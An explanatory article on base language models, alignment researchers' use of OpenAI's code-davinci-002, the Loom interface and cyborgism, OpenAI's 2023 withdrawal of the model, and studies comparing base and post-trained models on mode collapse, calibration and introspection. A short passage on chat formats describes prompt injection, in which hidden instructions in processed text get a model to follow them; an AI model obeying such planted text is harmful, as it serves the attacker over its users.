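# Base-model access for alignment researchers and the withdrawal of code-davinci-002

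## What is a base model, and why did alignment researchers use code-davinci-002?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Companies make chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, by training a base model further until it answers users helpfully. In the early 2020s OpenAI let outsiders use several of its base models over the internet. The most capable of them, code-davinci-002, became a tool for some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut the model down, and researchers protested.

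They complained that once a company withdraws a model, base or chat, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. They also complained that alignment research needs base models in particular. To judge that second complaint, you need to know how a base model works and what later training does to it.

### From prediction to a chat model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters on real documents to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This objective favours true, polite or useful text only to the extent that the training documents are true, polite or useful.

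*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes how a trained predictor generates text. Software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats. The result is called a completion. Two runs from the same prompt soon diverge, because one different token changes every prediction after it.

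A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token is picked more often. At T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperature has little effect where one token is almost certain. Reynolds and McDonell point out that a model often gives its top token a probability above 99%, and that forcing a different token there produces nonsense.

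Post-training covers all training after next-token prediction. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the company trains the model on good answers to requests. For its 2022 model text-davinci-002, OpenAI used answers that people had written, plus model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next step is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for text-davinci-003. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. The finished chat model still computes probabilities for the next token and is sampled in the same way, but the probabilities now favour what a helpful assistant would write.

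Given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", a chat model will reply that it is Canberra. A base model continues the prompt as the opening of a document of unknown kind. It may well answer, but it may equally continue with "What is the capital of Canada?", as a quiz sheet would, or with a traveller's complaint about having booked a flight to the wrong city. When a user asked davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, about the shapes of letters, it produced only more questions. To get an answer reliably, the user has to write a document in which the answer is likely to come next. For example, *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to a collection of early essays on GPT-3, reports that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a tutorial on Python's sorting function.

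### Which model was code-davinci-002?

OpenAI offered code-davinci-002 in a free, limited beta as part of Codex, its line of models for writing programs. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, the software developer Simon Willison described Codex as a GPT-3 variant fine-tuned for code and said people were using it for all sorts of other purposes. The model did well on ordinary language as well as code, and it readily picked up patterns from examples in the prompt. The publisher Hachette has an author page for it, *code-davinci-002*, which names three human editors. Alignment researchers described the model differently. The pseudonymous writer janus, who writes about language models, called it the GPT-3.5 base model.

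OpenAI's own records support janus more than Willison. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, includes code-davinci-002 under "Codex models", with a notice dated 20 March 2023. It also includes the model under "Base GPT models", beside ada, babbage, curie and davinci, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are in a separate group of InstructGPT models, OpenAI's name for models tuned to follow instructions. *GPT-3.5* reproduces a line from OpenAI's model index for researchers, a 2022 web page, now offline, that first made the name GPT-3.5 public. According to that line, OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

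Willison's description fits the earlier Codex better. In *GPT Lineage*, Rickard traces that model to a GPT-3 model with extra training on code from GitHub. Even if code-davinci-002 had a similar history, it could still be a base model, since training on code can also be next-token prediction.

Rickard also claims that code-davinci-002 combined Codex with instruction tuning, which would mean it was not a base model. OpenAI's grouping suggests otherwise, and OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the page for a later base model, describes GPT base models as "not trained with instruction following". OpenAI trained the model, while Rickard was reconstructing its history from outside, so OpenAI's classification deserves more weight. The label "base" therefore seems accurate in the sense that the model had no instruction tuning. It is less precise about the training data, because OpenAI has not published how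 much of the blend was code, and it would be a mistake to treat the model as a sample of ordinary English prose. Rickard does agree with janus that OpenAI built text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on top of code-davinci-002. This mattered most to researchers, since anyone with access could study the model from which ChatGPT was developed.

Price was another reason to use code-davinci-002. OpenAI lists davinci at $20 per million tokens and shows a dash instead of a price for code-davinci-002. This mattered because the people who valued the model most used a great many tokens.

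### Simulators and cyborgism

Janus began using GPT-3 in 2020, through the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, and spent hundreds of hours on it. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, janus argued that alignment theory had the wrong picture of such systems, and that GPT was none of the types of AI that theorists had expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* lists those types as agents with a built-in goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions.

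In the essay, janus compares a predictive model to the laws of physics in a simulation. The same laws carry any starting state forward, whether it contains people with opposing plans or only a rock. Similarly, the model continues whatever scene the prompt sets up. Janus calls the model the simulator and the characters and processes in its text simulacra. The model can write a villain who plans skillfully without sharing the villain's goal, and it may then write the villain's downfall because stories often go that way. Janus concludes that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own capability.

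Some readers on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, think the essay's central thesis is wrong and complain that people draw confident false conclusions from it. They argue that predicting what a writer will put next is a different task from imitating the writer. Defenders reply that "simulator" is a way of thinking and should be judged by whether it helps people anticipate what models do. The practical programme that grew out of the essay doesn't require the full thesis. It requires only that base models can continue many kinds of document in many voices, which anyone with access can check.

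That programme is cyborgism, in which people steer language models by hand to extend their own thinking about alignment. It is named after the 2023 post "Cyborgism". According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, Nicholas Kees conceived and wrote much of that post, and janus supplied background concepts and an appendix.

Cyborgism starts from a concern about the obvious alternative, building AI research assistants that work on their own. Base models make poor assistants because they have no steady goal, lose track of long documents, drift away from reality and vary greatly from one run to the next. The cyborgists argue that fixing each of these flaws is also a step towards the autonomous agents they fear. They would rather leave the model as it is and have a person supply the goals and the continuity.

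Seen this way, several of the defects become useful:

- A base model has no fixed assistant character, so it can continue a sceptic's referee report as readily as a manifesto. A chat model passes everything through one persona.
- It will reason from premises that are false or bizarre, and the user can wipe the context and start afresh, which a tired human colleague cannot do.
- Its outputs vary a great deal. A company selling to the public has to worry about the worst answer. A researcher looking for an idea can throw away forty-nine bad ones for the sake of the fiftieth.

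Janus reported using base models such as davinci and code-davinci-002 almost exclusively. A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, was working with code-davinci-002 that April. The team used the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT to refine its outputs, so even committed users did not think the base model was best at everything.

They acknowledged that short instructions tend to make a base model repeat itself, ask questions or change the subject, and that getting specific behaviour out of it takes careful prompting. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, written by a former housemate of janus, describes even the base version of GPT-4 as hard to keep in the role of a truly helpful assistant. A person working with a model that has no goals of its own may also get much less done than an autonomous agent would, because the person becomes the bottleneck. Drift is also a bigger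 problem in a scientific argument than in fiction, which can tolerate it. One false claim in the text makes further false claims more likely, since bad papers tend to continue as bad papers. The camp's participants thought that technical alignment research probably can't tolerate drift either.

The evidence that any of this speeds up research was mostly anecdotal. Janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been a massive direct help with alignment work, and that the benefit came from what they had learned about language models through long use, including odd behaviour that other people had missed. Their experience supports using base models as research assistants less than the programme's name suggests, and gives a stronger reason to study them.

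### A session on Loom

Janus built Loom for this style of work. Its maintainer, socketteer, describes it in *loom* as an experimental tree-based writing interface for GPT-3. A researcher who wants objections to a method for catching deceptive AI systems might run a session as follows.

1. The researcher writes the start of a document in which good objections would naturally occur, for instance the minutes of a seminar at which a well-known sceptic has just stood up.
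2. The researcher chooses a model, a temperature, a length of 100 tokens and four continuations. Users found temperatures between 0.5 and a little over 1 best, and mostly gibberish above 1.5.
3. Loom requests four completions of the same text and attaches them as four branches. In *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, a later version for a note-taking program, one keyboard shortcut does this.
4. The researcher reads all four. In one the sceptic makes an unfamiliar point, in another the seminar breaks for lunch. The researcher keeps the first, perhaps fixing a phrase, and prunes what is useless.
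5. The chosen branch is now part of the prompt, and the researcher asks for four continuations of that.
6. When a line of thought goes stale, the researcher climbs back to an earlier fork and tries a branch passed over before. Bookmarks mark the good places, and Loom saves the whole tree as a file.

Janus generated from fewer than five to about a hundred continuations at a fork, usually forked again within a paragraph, and often typed no more than half a sentence. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages. Code-davinci-002 wrote the essay *Language Ex Machina* this way from a one-line heading and a single punctuation mark, while janus chose among branches and occasionally made small edits. The essay sustains an argument about language as a kind of program over many paragraphs. It also attributes a famous line of Hegel's to the mathematician Georg Cantor, and most of its links lead nowhere,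 as janus warns the reader.

The person supplies far less of the information in such a text than chance does. Choosing one of four options supplies at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and only if all four were equally likely to be chosen. If one option is plainly better, and the researcher would pick it 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the choice supplies about 1.4 bits. Twenty choices therefore supply at most 40 bits over a text of about 2,000 tokens, or 0.02 bits per token. That is enough to single out one of 4²⁰ paths, roughly a trillion. If the random draws add 2 bits per token, a figure assumed here for illustration, they add 4,000 bits, a hundred times the most the person could supply.

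The opening prompt and any typed edits can add many more bits to the 40. One word freely chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, as much as nearly eight choices among four branches. Generating more branches is an inefficient way to gain control. A hundred options instead of four raise the ceiling from 2 bits to 6.6 per choice, but the model has to write 25 times as much. Forking more often is more efficient. Four options every 25 tokens allow up to 160 bits over the same 2,000 tokens, and the model still generates 8,000 tokens in total, though the person has to make eighty decisions instead of twenty. Janus's habit of forking within a paragraph makes sense given these numbers.

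They also limit the claim that the human does all the steering. Selection can set a direction, but the model and random sampling determine nearly all the details. When Reynolds and McDonell tested a similar interface on five users, they saw early the danger that people will slide into relying on whatever the model offers if generating text is easy and editing it is hard.

Choosing one of four continuations gives the researcher 2 bits of control only if the continuations differ in some way the researcher cares about. If a chat model gives nearly the same paragraph four times, a tendency called mode collapse, choosing one barely steers the text.

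## What happened when OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002?

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI emailed users of its Codex models to say that it would end support for the Codex API, the interface through which outside programs sent prompts to the models, on 23 March. A customer posted the email on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Who is still using Codex?*. The decision covered code-davinci-002, its predecessor code-davinci-001 and two smaller models. OpenAI encouraged everyone to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat model that then powered ChatGPT, because its GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding. OpenAI's list of retired models now gives GPT-4o as the replacement, which must be a later edit because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

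Some customers could not follow the advice. One had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, but GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only 4,096. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists a limit of 8,001 for code-davinci-002. Another customer found that prompts they had developed for Codex failed on ChatGPT. Others in the thread didn't much mind, because they already liked GPT-4 or ChatGPT for code. Willison called the decision a "major strategic misstep", arguing that three days' notice shook people's confidence in OpenAI just as competition was growing.

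OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick defended the withdrawal by saying that "Codex was free and in a limited beta, with heavy rate limits", and distinguished Codex from the company's widely available models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). That is a reasonable answer to a developer who had built a product on a beta, since developers know from the label that the service might change or end.

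Some researchers had seen the risk early. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) lists the possible loss of free access to Codex among its limitations, and its authors released their code and the model's outputs so that others could check the work. Others can use the outputs to check how the answers were scored, but they need the model itself to try a new question or a different prompt.

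### The reproducibility objection

On 21 March a Twitter user, jkronand (2023), protested on behalf of academics. jkronand had been writing a tutorial that combined recent prompting methods to get high scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tutorial's notebook used code-davinci-002, and jkronand said that all the papers in that field over the past year or so had used it too.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who study the limits of AI at Princeton, explained the objection in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a 2023 article for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Checking a published result requires the same model, because a small change in a model can have large effects on the tasks people use it for. If another researcher repeats the experiment on a newer model and gets a different answer, they can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the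 two models behave differently.

*Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback* (May 2023) shows how much swapping models can change results. It reports scores for GenRead, a method in which the model writes a background passage before answering a question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GenRead scored 44.2 with code-davinci-002 and 38.2 with text-davinci-003. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the scores were 37.5 and 36.6. The swap lowered the score by six points on one test and less than one on the other, and nobody could have corrected for it in advance. The paper also leaves out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI had announced that it would keep updating both.

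The notice reached Nguyen, Babe and colleagues in the middle of the experiment reported in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024). They had recruited 120 students from three American institutions who had finished one introductory programming course. Each student saw examples of what eight small programs should do and described the programs in English. The model then tried to write working code from the descriptions. The researchers wanted to know why some students did better than others. If the model had changed halfway through, a difference between earlier and later students could have come from the students or from the model.

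Narayanan and Kapoor estimated the number of affected papers by searching the computer science section of arXiv, a preprint server, for abstracts written after August 2021 that contained the word "Codex". They found 96, which they thought was probably an undercount because it left out unfinished papers and papers at other venues. The search would also miss papers that used the model without naming it in the abstract. But some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without running experiments on it, or used one of the other three models. The count supports their phrase "about a hundred academic papers" reasonably well, but not the "hundreds" they mention elsewhere in the article.

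Narayanan and Kapoor were also too pessimistic about OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI offered dated snapshots, copies of a model that it promised not to change, but committed to keeping them for only three months. They concluded that the prospects for reproducible research on those models were "dim-to-nonexistent". OpenAI ended up keeping the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo available until September 2024 and the GPT-4 snapshot from the same month until March 2026, though researchers couldn't have planned on that in 2023.

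People who replied to jkronand were less sympathetic. One said that academics should have used open-source models, since OpenAI's were never open. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agreed and recommended open models such as BLOOM for future work, though this could not help papers already written about Codex. Another reply granted that the scholarly concern was legitimate but warned against putting too much effort into studying the behaviour of particular models when the best ones change so quickly. That is a good reason to care less about a paper that only measured how well code-davinci-002 did at something, but a weaker objection to one that compared two prompting methods, because, as jkronand answered, the researcher then wants to hold the model fixed. jkronand also conceded that text-davinci-003 was probably a close replacement, but had not tested it in detail because of the cost. The GenRead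 scores suggest that how closely it matches depends heavily on the task.

### The objection about base models

The reproducibility objection applies to chat models as well as base models. If OpenAI had kept a frozen chat model online for ten years, researchers could have repeated every experiment on it, but it would have been little use to someone who needed a model without post-training. Conversely, a new and better base model would have suited many cyborgists even if nobody could ever again repeat an experiment on code-davinci-002.

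There is little public record of what alignment researchers wrote in the week of the notice, so their case has to come mostly from what they wrote about the model at other times. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, janus recommended code-davinci-002 to people who wanted uncensored and creative outputs, and said it had helped janus develop many original ideas. Users who followed OpenAI's advice to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo would have lost the kind of outputs for which janus recommended the model. The March email shows that OpenAI saw Codex as a product for coding tasks and considered a better coding model a suitable replacement.

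Developers did make a related complaint at the time. In *Who is still using Codex?* one user wrote that GPT-3.5 Turbo had too much fine-tuning for a specific purpose. Another suspected that OpenAI meant to phase out text completion so that it could put more guardrails around what people did with its models. This second complaint is partly about the interface. The completion interface continues any text, whereas the chat interface requires the text to be divided into messages. A base model needs a completion interface, but so did text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF. OpenAI could therefore have kept the completion interface without keeping a base model.

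One argument for the chat format was that it lowers the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text a model processes and the model follows them. Chat reduces this risk by putting the developer's instructions and the user's text in separate messages. One forum user called that benefit huge, and OpenAI later gave it as a reason for preferring chat. A researcher writing with Loom hardly needs this protection, though it is very important for a company that runs a customer service bot.

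Not all alignment researchers treated the loss as fatal. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to cyborgism from May 2023, warned that companies might release fewer leading base models in future. But it also predicted that open models such as BLOOM and GPT-J would remain available in base form, and it treated cyborgism as a practice that could carry over to later models. The introduction doesn't settle whether those open models were good enough to replace code-davinci-002.

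### Access for approved researchers

Before the shutdown date, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly reversed the decision. "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," he wrote in a Twitter post that The Decoder reproduced, and he promised to keep supporting it for researchers. A user on the developer forum noted that nobody had yet explained who would count as a researcher. OpenAI then directed people to apply to its Researcher Access Program through a form.

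Narayanan and Kapoor found this inadequate. OpenAI decided whom to approve, and it had not explained how long applicants would wait or how many it would accept. It also offered access only "for a limited period of time", and gave no end date. The time limit was the more serious problem for reproducibility, because researchers may need to check a paper years after its publication. The approval process was the greater concern for a cyborgist who wanted to use the model that month.

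Some alignment researchers kept or regained their access. The AI Safety Camp team was still working with code-davinci-002 in mid-April, three weeks after the date in the email. The evidence on who else had access is poor. One informal count found only janus and perhaps two others with direct access, plus some people who used the model through them, but it may well have missed academic groups. The three editors of the poetry collection that Hachette published under the model's name also applied for access, apparently without success.

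### Why OpenAI's records give two shutdown dates

OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 twice because of this reversal. The first date, 23 March 2023, is the one it announced for all customers, and the second, 4 January 2024, is when the remaining access ended. Nguyen and colleagues likewise report that OpenAI put off the shutdown until early 2024 after public concern.

OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023), an entry in the company's public log of technical faults, confirms that OpenAI kept the model running past the shutdown date it first announced. The model failed at 4:32 p.m. Pacific time on 2 June 2023 and recovered fifteen minutes later, so OpenAI's engineers were still monitoring and repairing it more than two months after that date.

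The final notice came on 6 July 2023, and this time OpenAI gave six months' warning. *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that OpenAI would retire most of its older completion models, partly to make better use of its computing capacity. Chat already made up 97% of its API GPT usage. OpenAI would label the completion interface "legacy" and had no plans to release new models publicly on it. Since a base model continues a plain document, this in effect told the public to expect no further base models from OpenAI after babbage-002 and davinci-002, the two replacements in the same announcement.

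The 97% figure is a good reason for a company to concentrate on chat, but a poor measure of what the other 3% was worth to research, since experiments by a few dozen people would make up a tiny share of millions of commercial requests. The chat interface still lacked features that some of these researchers relied on. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet supply log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, and that it was still trying to reduce the "chattiness" of its chat models.

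The announcement's table of retiring models omits code-davinci-002, probably because ordinary customers had already lost access to it. In its longer list of retired models, OpenAI recommends replacing davinci with davinci-002, another base model, but replacing code-davinci-002 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI described that model as trained similarly to text-davinci-003, so it had been through post-training. In both March and July, OpenAI advised users of its best public base model to switch to a model that wasn't a base model.

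Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, offered another route for a while. Microsoft listed code-davinci-002 in its East US and West Europe regions, but only for customers who had set up the model before 6 July 2023.

### Proxy access and GPT-4 base

People who had access to code-davinci-002 began to share it. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* invited applications from AI safety researchers and creative writers. With proxy access, an applicant sends a prompt to someone who has approved access, and that person's software passes it to OpenAI and returns the completion. The offer was informal and not an OpenAI programme. It recommended Loom for working with the model, and listed davinci-002 and Cohere's xlarge as base models that anyone could use without applying. OpenAI announced davinci-002 in July 2023, so the invitation dates from the second half of that year.

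Proxy access let more people use the model, including writers, whom OpenAI's research programme had not been set up to serve. But applicants now depended on the intermediary to admit them and on OpenAI to keep approving the intermediary. The arrangement could also last only as long as the model remained available.

OpenAI did offer a few researchers a stronger base model. A commenter on *The Compleat Cybornaut* linked to a tweet of 22 March 2023 in which Altman seemed to promise them GPT-4 base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training. The application form for the Researcher Access Program restricted the model to "a limited subset of researchers" who studied alignment or the risks and effects of AI. The commenter urged applicants to tell others how they fared, because little was known about whether OpenAI answered applications, whether it would tolerate tools like Loom, which use far more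 computing power than ordinary prompting, or whether researchers could publish what the model wrote.

By November 2023, janus had used GPT-4 base and found it far more capable than code-davinci-002, but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share its outputs. The impressions janus posted that month describe the model's writing at length, with only the word "redacted" where an example should appear. For janus, GPT-4 base more than made up for the loss of code-davinci-002 as a tool. Other researchers could neither run the model nor read its outputs, so they had to rely on janus's description.

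## What does a base model show that a chat model does not?

A chat model's behavior may come from pretraining, the stage in which it learned to predict text, or from post-training. Researchers can tell which only if they also have the base model, because they can then give both models the same test and see what post-training changed.

OpenAI compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the knowledge seems to have come from pretraining. GPT-4 base did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists popular misconceptions, but post-training with RLHF improved the score a lot. Outsiders with access only to the post-trained model could not have told that these two strengths had different origins.

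The origin of a behaviour affects what to do about it. Suppose a chat model flatters its users. If its base model also writes flattering replies when the prompt is a conversation with an assistant, the habit probably comes from the training documents, which the developer could filter. If the base model doesn't, the developer should look at what the human raters rewarded. The comparison only works if the chat model was made from that base model, and an argument about mode collapse in 2022 and 2023 went wrong partly for this reason.

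### Mode collapse and the wrong suspect

Suppose a question has four reasonable answers, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is 1.85 bits. If you sample four answers, all four will match only 3.5% of the time (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.2⁴ + 0.1⁴). Now suppose post-training raises the probability of the most likely answer to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01 each. The entropy falls to 0.24 bits, and all four samples match 89% of the time.

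*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) compares text-davinci-002 with davinci, the GPT-3 base model. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to the question, often with more than 99% probability on each token. Davinci's replies varied. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42. Janus also changed part of text-davinci-002's answer about bugs and had the model continue from there. The new text usually fit the change for a sentence or so, then returned to almost the same ending.

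Some people suggested turning up the temperature. Janus tried 1.4, which made little difference, and 1.9, which soon produced incoherent text. If each of the four answers in the invented example is a single token, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share 0.05% of the probability, the favourite still has 82% at a temperature of 1.4. At 1.9 it falls to 23%, but the nonsense rises to 71% and the three sensible alternatives have only 6% between them. No temperature can restore the alternatives' original probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, because post-training made them equal and tokens with equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature, so only the base model still has that information.

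The essay's first title named RLHF as the cause of text-davinci-002's odd behaviour. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus had talked about the behaviour being "due to RLHF" for months, with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. OpenAI had instead used instruction tuning, partly on model outputs. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said that these outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If RLHF had made some of those models narrow, instruction tuning could have copied the narrowness. Outsiders couldn't check, since they had neither the earlier models nor the data.

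In March 2023 researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had written the essay, tested the idea again in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not collapse to 97. At first they used davinci as the base model, and on one prompt it had the lowest entropy of all. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both text-davinci models on code-davinci-002. When the researchers switched to that model, the low-entropy result went away, but they still found no consistent pattern of higher entropy in the base model. Janus's main comparisons had also used davinci, so some of the differences janus saw may have come from a different pretraining run. To settle the question, researchers needed code-davinci-002, which OpenAI withdrew from general use that same month.

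The re-test also had weaknesses, since it measured the entropy of only one token, the number, on four prompts. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who had generated a lot of poetry with these models, replied that this could miss the problem entirely. A model might have many ways to word each sentence of a story and still end every story with a wedding party. In Gwern's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 and hardly ever wrote a usable poem. That is also an impression, but Gwern is right about the measurement. Entropy at one token measures only how predictable that token is, so a high value does not show that whole texts vary.

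### Do the probabilities still mean anything?

Gwern also argued that post-training takes away a useful technique. With a base model, you can sample, say, twenty completions, average the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, and keep the completion with the highest average. Using the average instead of the sum avoids favouring short completions. Gwern found that this technique improved GPT-3's output a lot and said it works only on base models, because RLHF distorts the probabilities.

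OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that GPT-4 base was close to perfectly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made its calibration much worse. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be correct.

But ranking answers requires only that their order be right. If post-training turns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, calibration gets worse but the best answer still comes first. OpenAI's result doesn't show whether post-training also changed the order, so it doesn't establish Gwern's "only". Some loss of calibration is also desirable in an assistant. If a model's best estimate is that a claim is 80% likely to be true, a helpful assistant replies "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth.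 The chat model's probabilities then measure how likely it is to give each reply, rather than how likely the claim is to be true.

More recent work has found the GPT-4 result in other base models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran over 650 evaluations at Apple on open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer.

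Their explanation is based on the training objective. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its top answers but is right only 60% of the time. If each answer is counted as right or wrong, its average loss is −(0.6 log₂ 0.7 + 0.4 log₂ 0.3), about 1.00 bits. Lowering the confidence to 60% cuts the loss to 0.97 bits. Pretraining favours every such correction, so a model that can predict how it is likely to answer should end up calibrated. When the researchers had base models reason step by step through mathematics problems, calibration broke down, as the theory predicts, because the model can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

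Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO) was not. DPO serves much the same purpose as RLHF, and trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. This comparison can separate the effects of instruction tuning and DPO, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could properly separate the kinds of post-training used for text-davinci-002.

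### What newer comparisons have found

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) repeated janus's random-number test with much better controls. West and Potts compared the open-weight Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to four post-trained versions of each, three from Tulu, an open set of post-training recipes, and one from Meta, Llama's developer. Each model produced 1,500 integers between 0 and 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models were much closer to uniform, though they also chose 7 most often. So the bias probably began in pretraining, perhaps because people also like to pick 7, and post-training made it far stronger.

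They then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, and a version of hide-and-seek, against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and picked the best reply. The more predictable a model is, the more it loses. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
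|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

As in the calibration results, instruction tuning did less damage than the recipes that included preference training. Janus's suspicion of RLHF therefore seems better supported now than it was by the evidence janus originally gave, though these experiments used other models and mostly a different algorithm. West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest in which people judged the base models' poems the most original but tended to find the post-trained models' poems more pleasant. The contest was too small to be strong evidence, but its results are consistent with what Gwern had noticed.

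*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether base models predict people's decisions better than post-trained models do. The study used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families, including open-weight ones such as Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The researchers gave each model the game so far and compared the probability it assigned to a choice, such as "accept", with what the person had done. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22.

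The result reversed in simpler settings, where post-trained models won by about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave, which works until the players start to bluff and retaliate. A chat model used to simulate human users or overseers may therefore behave better than real people would. But the 213 to 22 score doesn't show how large the wins were, and it excludes pairs in which both models predicted badly.

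Post-training also seems to help with introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the Claude models that Anthropic offered to customers, along with some unreleased variants and base models. He recorded a model's internal activity when it read about a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference back in while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and never claimed to notice one in 100 trials without an injection. None of the base models did better than chance, because they often reported injections that hadn't happened.

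Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this on Claude's base models, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used open-weight models to find out where the ability comes from. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought in 42% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one. The paper also tested OLMo 3.1, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. The base and instruction-tuned copies couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial, but the copy made after direct preference optimization (DPO) could.

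To find out why, the researchers trained the instruction-tuned copy further and measured the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers gave +14.4 percentage points. Ordinary training on only the preferred answers gave −13.5, and DPO with the preferred and rejected answers swapped gave −21.8. The model apparently has to learn from the contrast between good and bad answers. Post-training also partly suppresses the ability it creates. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests in Gemma, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

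A base model's "yes" needs careful interpretation because the model is continuing a document about injected thoughts, in which "yes" would be a natural next line. A high false alarm rate therefore doesn't prove that the model has no access to its own state. The researchers also traced the detection mechanism inside the post-trained Gemma and found no such mechanism in the base model, which is better evidence than the answers alone. They needed the parameters of both versions to do this, and prompt access, which is all OpenAI ever offered with code-davinci-002, would not have been enough.

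### What janus noticed in GPT-4 base

None of these experiments used a base model as strong, for its time, as GPT-4 base. The main public evidence on that model's open-ended writing is informal, and much of it comes from notes janus posted in November 2023. According to those notes, all four continuations generated from the same point were often technically correct and insightful, whereas code-davinci-002 had produced a lot of nonsense on technical subjects.

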